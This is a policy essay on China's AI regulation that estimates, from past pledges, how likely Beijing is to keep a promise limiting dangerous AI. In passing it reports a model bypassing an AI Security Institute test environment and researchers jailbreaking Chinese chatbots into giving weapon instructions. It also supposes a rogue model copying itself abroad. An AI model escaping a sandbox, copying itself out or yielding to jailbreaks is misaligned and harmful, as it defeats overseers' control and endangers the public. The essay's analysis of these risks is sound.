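The Chinese government can control AI companies when it wants to. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before they can legally offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the register, which contained 302 services by the end of 2024.

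The assessment covers mostly what a model says. Under TC260's standard, a company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample. The standard lists 31 risks, from undermining the political system to discrimination and leaking trade secrets, but loss of control is not among them. The registration rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. If AI began to speed up its own development, as TC260 fears, the first signs would probably appear inside a company, in these exempt models.

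Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, always with a hidden mark in the file's data and in many cases with one that users can see. Regulators have enforced their AI rules in campaigns. By their own count, they took action against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content in the first phase of one campaign in spring 2025. On 15 July 2026 new binding rules took effect for AI services that imitate people, such as companion chatbots. Two of the country's largest technology companies changed their products in response. As the date approached, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised human-like agents.

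These rules meet most of the tests of effort, since they have an agency, a legal text and penalties. They also serve the Party's aim of controlling what people see and say online, which it had long before generative AI. Their success is good evidence that the state can regulate AI companies, but weaker evidence that it will make them limit dangerous capabilities.

A general AI law could close the gap, but China had not passed one by December 2026. The State Council put a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and dropped it in 2025. That October the legislature instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing power and to strengthening ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it gives companies no specific duties. In May 2026 the government confirmed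 that it was speeding up work on a comprehensive law, according to Free Press Journal.

### Safety beside the growth targets

In its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025, the State Council set a goal for new kinds of intelligent devices and AI agents to reach over 70 percent of potential users by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. The guidelines also call for systems of AI monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as Chen and Gu point out, but set no date for them. In July 2026, Xi called for such systems worldwide.

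The five-year plan for 2026–2030 follows the same pattern. In a passage quoted by a Party magazine in June 2026, the planners promise to speed up innovation and to "deepen and expand" AI Plus. The Party also called, in its October 2025 guidelines for the plan, for better laws, policies, standards and ethical rules on AI, and for stronger capabilities to protect national security in fields including AI. However, the plan's table of main targets has no line for AI safety, so a provincial official can gain credit for spreading AI but has no safety quota to meet.

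Government funding also favors AI development over safety. In early 2025 the government announced an AI investment fund of 8.2 billion dollars, by Singer's figure, but it has announced no safety fund on that scale.

### "Development is paramount"

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for companies to pace the development of the most advanced AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Senior Chinese figures responded at a forum in Hong Kong, Free Press Journal reported in December. Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a government-linked institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace,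 not powerful people with vested interests.

Both men advise the government but do not speak for it, and neither rejected all limits. Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design or rewrite their own goals. Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and wanted the law to require companies to report incidents. He also said the two governments should agree on what counts as an AI accident, which suggests they had not yet done so. Xue Lan, who chaired the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. If he is right, Gao's restrictions would be hard to apply in time.

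Two commentaries in official media had already treated the danger from AI as mainly a problem of American companies. After the Hugging Face break-in, a July article on Qiushi's website said that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk, but that the answer was "by no means" to refuse to develop or use AI. It blamed the incident on an American approach that puts the market before safety, and it asked the world's leading companies to add guardrails. In September, a commentary in the newspaper Beijing Youth Daily argued that disasters come from people, not technology. It claimed that Chinese people are calmer about AI than Westerners because their state will correct any force that threatens the public's basic welfare. Neither piece is government policy, but their view makes it easier to take loss of control seriously and still see no reason for Chinese companies to slow down.

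Chinese developers are pursuing self-improving AI, a capability that worries TC260. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that they were trying to close the gap with Anthropic. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

In mid-November, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, the Party magazine Qiushi itself published a much darker article, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Five months earlier, a contributor to the magazine had dismissed the panic that machines will replace people as a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic misjudgement.

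Readers disagree about how significant the November article is. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The Party's Central Committee publishes the journal, so the editors probably didn't print such a warning carelessly, especially in the week of a summit. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. The meaning of the key term is also uncertain, since some Chinese readers understand it as a looser "intelligence burst", which could mean only rapid progress.

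The article contains no call to slow down, and it does not change what companies have to do. If Zhipu succeeds in making a model that trains itself, the registration rules will apply only when the company offers the model to the public.

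## What does the record imply for China's AI safety statements?

China has not promised to limit which AI models its companies train or release, so its record is not direct evidence of whether it would keep such a promise. But 28 of its other pledges have come due, and they give a starting estimate if one can tell which ones its AI statements resemble.

The estimate matters because a common argument in the American AI industry depends on it. According to *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), the argument is that America must slow down before it builds an AI that escapes human control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Thompson often hears such reasoning from people who begin by saying they are not experts on China.

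### Matching AI statements to past pledges

Several of China's AI promises are build-out pledges. The training places and weather warnings it has offered other countries resemble the money it offered Africa and the WHO, and writing standards belongs in the same group. In November 2026 the market regulator said that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, 29 on general matters such as data governance and 49 on uses such as smart cities, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) gives the industry ministry's count. China could easily keep a promise to write more, because its companies gain when others adopt their methods. But the number of standards, like the number of gigawatts, can grow without a matching gain in what people wanted from it.

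Other statements depend on the United States taking part. Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an AI dialogue, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). They agreed to it again in September, but no meeting seems to have taken place. The closest precedents are the drug talks, which Beijing once suspended over Taiwan, and China's purchases under trade deals. China is on track to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026 but has bought only a fraction of the other farm goods, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*.

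The understanding that people will take part in military decisions most resembles the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking, because outsiders cannot inspect compliance with either. The hacking agreement had published wording, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the November talks mentioned the military understanding.

Officials also keep saying an AI law is coming. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC said the agency was speeding up legislation to cover AI from development to use. He added that companies should disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*. A law that covers development could reach models that companies use only internally, which today's registration rules exempt. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* mentions a transition period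 and regular reviews of enforcement, but no date for the law itself.

| AI statement | Nearest past pledges | What became of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training places, weather warnings, standards | wind and solar targets; Africa funding; WHO money | met early; met in part; not yet testable |
| Dialogue and incident channel with Washington | drug talks; Phase One purchases | suspended in 2022, later resumed; missed |
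| An AI law, without a date | forced-labour conventions; procurement agreement; civil and political covenant | met; missed; unratified after 28 years |
| People take part in nuclear and military decisions | 2015 hacking agreement | missed after about a year |
| Limits on training or release (not yet promised) | strict control of new coal plants; 2015 hacking agreement; end of CFC production | missed; missed; met in part |

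The three cases in the last row are discouraging, and each resembles AI in a different way. Provinces wanted growth from coal plants, as officials now want it from AI. The hacking was secret and brought in technology. The CFC-11 makers broke a ban that the government could barely monitor.

### An estimate from the counts

The rule of succession is a simple way to turn a few cases into a forecast. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so the forecast is (kept + 1) / (total + 2). This gives 50 percent when there are no cases and never gives 0 or 100 percent, which would be far too confident after only three cases.

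| Past pledges that are due | Fully met | Total | Estimate | Estimate if partly met pledges count as kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 11 | 28 | 40% | 73% |
| Build-out | 4 | 8 | 50% | 70% |
| Restraint | 5 | 17 | 32% | 74% |
| Restraint, central government could largely comply by its own order | 5 | 7 | 67% | 78% |
| Restraint, many firms, provinces or agencies had to comply | 0 | 10 | 8% | 67% |
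| Coal control, hacking and CFC-11 only | 0 | 3 | 20% | 40% |

A reasonable starting estimate of the chance that China would keep a promise to limit training or release is 32 percent, though 17 cases leave a lot of room for error. If all success rates seemed equally likely before looking at these cases, there is a 90 percent chance that the true rate is between 16 and 50 percent.

The last column is too generous for some AI promises. A half-kept promise on coal still leaves less carbon dioxide in the air than a broken one, but a limit on self-improving AI that one leading company ignores might achieve very little. Partial compliance is worth more against ordinary misuse, because each additional safeguarded model leaves criminals one fewer to choose from.

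The 32 percent figure also applies only if China has made the promise. If there is a one-in-four chance that it will make the promise, the chance that it will both make and keep it is about 8 percent.

### How far should a speech move the estimate?

Evidence should change the estimate only if it is more likely from a government that would keep the promise than from one that would not. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let K mean that China would keep a promise to limit dangerous AI, and let E be the new evidence:

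P(K given E) = P(E given K) × P(K) / [P(E given K) × P(K) + P(E given not K) × P(not K)]

P(K), the estimated probability before the evidence that the government would keep the promise, is 0.32 here. The other numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose a government that would keep the promise has a 95 percent chance of making a speech like Xi's in Shanghai, and a government that would not has an 85 percent chance, because the speech is easy to make and pleases foreign audiences. The speech then raises the estimate from 32 percent to 0.95 × 0.32 / (0.95 × 0.32 + 0.85 × 0.68), or 34 percent.

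Suppose Beijing orders a leading company to abandon a training run because the model looks dangerous, even though this would put the company further behind its American rivals. A government that doesn't care about the danger would seldom do that. If the chance of such an order is 50 percent for a government that cares and 10 percent for one that doesn't, the estimate rises to 70 percent.

| Evidence | Assumed chance if China would keep the promise | Assumed chance if it would not | New estimate, starting from 32% |
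| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A speech on the dangers of AI | 95% | 85% | 34% |
| No such speech in several years | 5% | 15% | 14% |
| An order that stops a leading company's training run | 50% | 10% | 70% |
| No such order or rule by the end of 2028 | 50% | 90% | 21% |

Silence would have been stronger evidence than the speeches are, because almost any government that took the risk seriously would have mentioned it by now. The tenth speech adds almost nothing to the estimate, because ministers and ambassadors repeat the line on AI safety that the leadership has chosen. If the speeches were independent, ten of them would raise the estimate to 59 percent on these numbers.

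### A recent act with mixed motives

In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of restricted exports. The proposal goes further than a speech but falls short of an act that requires a real sacrifice. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the aim was to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

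ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export a model's core technology if training took at least 10^26 calculations, if the model has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's top ten on some measure such as performance or usage. No released Chinese model is known to have reached the first threshold, and the largest used about a fifth of that amount, but four exceed the second. Companies must already register such exports while the draft is under review, which earlier revisions of the list did not require.

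A government unconcerned about losing control of AI might well have written the same rules. They protect Chinese companies' technology from foreign rivals, and Xi has long described intellectual property as a matter of national security. They would also give Beijing something to bargain with, as its controls on rare earths do. The draft does not limit what companies train in China, and exports involving open-source AI would get simplified treatment, such as automatic licensing. If the two chances are 60 and 40 percent, again only as an illustration, the controls raise the estimate from 32 to 41 percent.

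### Reasons to trust the AI promises less

Most of the pledges China met early made money for its companies. Solar firms gained from every extra gigawatt, but a limit on advanced AI would cost the companies it covered. Those companies want to go faster. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion parameters. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, said Chinese developers may need to speed up so that they can "also feel the risks" Americans talk about, according to Mint's *AI race*.

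Outsiders can also see less of what an AI company does. Global Energy Monitor can count coal plants, and a station in Korea can detect CFC-11 carried by the wind, but a data centre may look the same whether it is training a model or doing ordinary work. Foreigners can test a model once a company releases it. In August, Kimi K3 bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Outsiders could not have run that test if Moonshot had kept the model to itself. If the export controls make companies release fewer models openly, foreigners will be able to check less.

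AI also changes faster than the fields covered by China's earlier pledges. China's standards committee has rewritten its AI safety framework every September since 2024 to keep up with the technology. The CFC-11 breach and the WTO dispute over car parts each lasted for years but did limited damage to the ozone layer and to foreign carmakers.

### Reasons to trust them more

Losing control of AI would threaten the Communist Party itself, unlike most of the other dangers in the record. Burning coal never put the Party's rule at risk, and commercial hacking served the state. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an essay on LessWrong, argues on similar grounds that the Party should welcome cheap precautions.

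That motive works only if China's leaders think the danger is close. Chan writes in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies work on self-improving AI but think a runaway process is still a long way off, partly because they have less computing power. Policymakers seem to agree. Many in China also trust the state to handle a rogue AI. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes the likely response as cutting the power and the internet and arresting the people responsible. Officials who believe in this plan have less reason to slow AI development beforehand. The plan might not work against a model that had already copied itself to computers abroad.

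A second reason for trust is that very few companies would have to obey. Three companies (Moonshot, Baidu and Alibaba) made the four models above two trillion parameters, far fewer than the provinces and companies on which Xi's coal promise depended. The number of actors decides which row of the table applies. The estimate is nearer 67 percent if Beijing can impose a limit with a few instructions, and nearer 8 percent if the limit depends on the conduct of many firms. Mint cites a count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, but most are far from the frontier. This advantage disappears once a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then change the model and the government would have to control its users as well.

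The state has also shown that it can make AI companies obey. It enforces its content rules, and it forced the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, after the deal was signed. The order was costly to a private company, though its purpose was to keep technology in Chinese hands.

Enforcement has been much weaker on other dangers. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, reported in 2025 that his team easily got models from DeepSeek and Alibaba to give instructions for making drugs, explosives and a biological weapon. The team used a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. China's regulator had approved chatbots from both companies, but it tests mainly for other things. Chinese law doesn't require developers to check whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons,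 according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*.

### Other sets of cases

An analyst could start from China's own regulation of technology instead of its climate and trade pledges. Since 2022 China has introduced binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI, labels for AI-generated content, and human-like chatbots. Counting these as five out of five gives an estimate of 86 percent, but the count includes only rules that officials finished. Adding the unfinished general AI law lowers the estimate to 75 percent.

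Such rules may not predict limits on frontier AI well, since most of them serve the Party's control of information. Self-driving cars might be a closer match, because safety competes with growth there. China has several standards for them, yet in 2025 a test car from Hello Auto, which had entered the business only months before, ran over two pedestrians in Hunan. Colville adds that provincial governments have often overridden safety rules to meet goals set in Beijing. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describe Chinese AI policy as moving in cycles, one of which began with DeepSeek's breakthrough. Five successes from a strict period may therefore be weak evidence about a permissive one.

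China's AI promises can also be compared with those made by other governments and by AI companies. Compliance with the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024 is patchy worldwide, and no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them by 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. NDTV cites a count by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, in which five of China's ten leading developers reported safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026. American policy has also been unstable. A 2025 rule on AI exports that used the same 10^26 threshold lasted four months before the next administration withdrew it. This comparison gives low estimates of how reliably anyone keeps AI promises, so much of the doubt about China's would apply to any country's.

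Arms control is another candidate, but it concerns military promises, which the 40 pledges leave out.

### Three ways to read Beijing

Some analysts think Chinese officials are truly worried about AI. MIRI's collection of quotations includes some from Zeng Yi, a scientist and one of CnAISDA's leaders, who told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction and signed a 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments. Sheehan (2024) argues more carefully, in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, that scientists have more influence on policy in China than in America and that their concern reached the leadership. In July 2024 the Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety, in a passage alongside food safety, biosecurity and disaster relief. They dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section, so they meant something other than censorship.

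Sheehan gave little weight to China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration, because it imposed no new duties and Beijing feared being left out of international rule-making. He suggested watching whether China created an institution to test advanced models. CnAISDA, which appeared seven months after the Party's call, doesn't test them, so by that standard the evidence since 2024 has been disappointing. Research is more encouraging, as the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a column in Jewish World Review.

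Colville doubts the official motives, noting that the State Council's 2017 AI plan listed China's international standing as the main benefit, ahead of security and economic growth. An official commentary said the 2025 safety framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. But another commentary, on the regulator's website, said the framework's new principle on loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Both aims could be sincere. A government that wants to sell AI abroad also has a reason to make it safe, at least in ways that buyers notice.

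In a second article for the China Media Project, Colville argues that "safety" in China means political security first. The official standard for testing chatbots lists violations of "core socialist values" first among its risks. Sample questions that one of the bodies behind the standard helped write treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the safety commitments of December 2024 also helped draft the standard. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so foreigners can easily take it to mean what they hope it means. Colville's reading explains the binding rules well, but not why the Party placed AI safety beside biosecurity in 2024 or why the security minister wrote about risks from advanced American models in September 2026.

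On the third view, Beijing accepts that the risk is real but refuses American terms for dealing with it. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium said on the Trivium China Podcast that China won't accept the premise that its own progress is the problem. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) reports that when Amodei proposed pacing frontier AI development, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, who called AI a "core sovereignty capability" and said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Washington also refused to slow down. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) notes that Trump wanted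 to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said that China wanted the same.

The third view fits the evidence best, although it is also the easiest to fit to any evidence. It accounts for the domestic rules, the safety framework's tougher wording and the refusal to slow down. Gao Wen's record supports a version of it. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on self-improving AI that said the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without countermeasures. In 2024 he called human-level AI a distant possibility, and by late 2026 he was saying that development is paramount. Someone who believes the danger is grave but far away can hold all these positions, and will probably support limits later than Americans want.

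If this view is right, the practical conclusion for Washington is that China is more likely to accept limits it can present as its own than limits an American company has proposed. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel" and warns, in a passage that Jewish World Review quotes, that without some view of each other's work both governments will "assume the worst". Beijing could present the fentanyl ban as its own because it made the ban a Chinese rule, though it had promised it as part of a truce. The Phase One purchases, whose targets served American demands, went badly.

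### Signs that would change the estimate

Each of these signs resembles something that has already happened with an earlier pledge.

| Sign | Past case | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A binding duty to test for dangerous abilities, covering models used only inside a company | class-wide fentanyl ban, in force within five months of the promise | up |
| Regulators hold back a leading model for a danger other than political content | end of the rare-earth duties, which China valued | up |
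| Safety targets in officials' evaluations | carbon grading of provinces | up, once someone fails |
| Beijing reports an incident at a Chinese company before foreigners find it | CFC-11, where officials first denied the claims | up |
| The dialogue with Washington keeps meeting during a dispute over Taiwan | drug talks, suspended in 2022 | up |
| Outside testers check the companies' own safety results | HFC-23, where measurements contradicted the reports | up if they match, down if not |
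| Companies rush out models before a limit takes effect | record coal proposals in 2025 | down |
| Officials redefine a limit so that companies already meet it | carbon intensity in 2026 | down |
| Companies move restricted work to subsidiaries abroad | captive coal plants in Indonesia | down |
| The AI law slips again | procurement agreement, promised "as soon as possible" | down |

The first sign would be the most useful because the government could produce it by its own order, which is how it kept every restraint pledge that it fully met. The LessWrong essay suggests rules at least as strong as SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. It argues that American leaders won't take Chinese speeches seriously while Chinese companies' safety practices are worse than those of the least careful American companies. A draft cybercrime law that NDTV describes would be a smaller step, since it would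 require companies to prevent the use of their models for writing malicious code.

The seventh sign may appear soon. The draft export controls exempt technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the final version takes effect. Some releases would be a normal commercial response. It would be more worrying if regulators encouraged companies to rush out models, as provinces encouraged a rush with coal.

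China developed its current AI rules without a serious accident at one of its own companies. Schaefer thinks a major security incident is the one thing that could change Beijing's view of open models. Based on how Beijing handled Covid, she expects it would tell outsiders little about such an incident. An accident could therefore lead Beijing to impose strict limits on Chinese companies but leave the incident channel with Washington unused.
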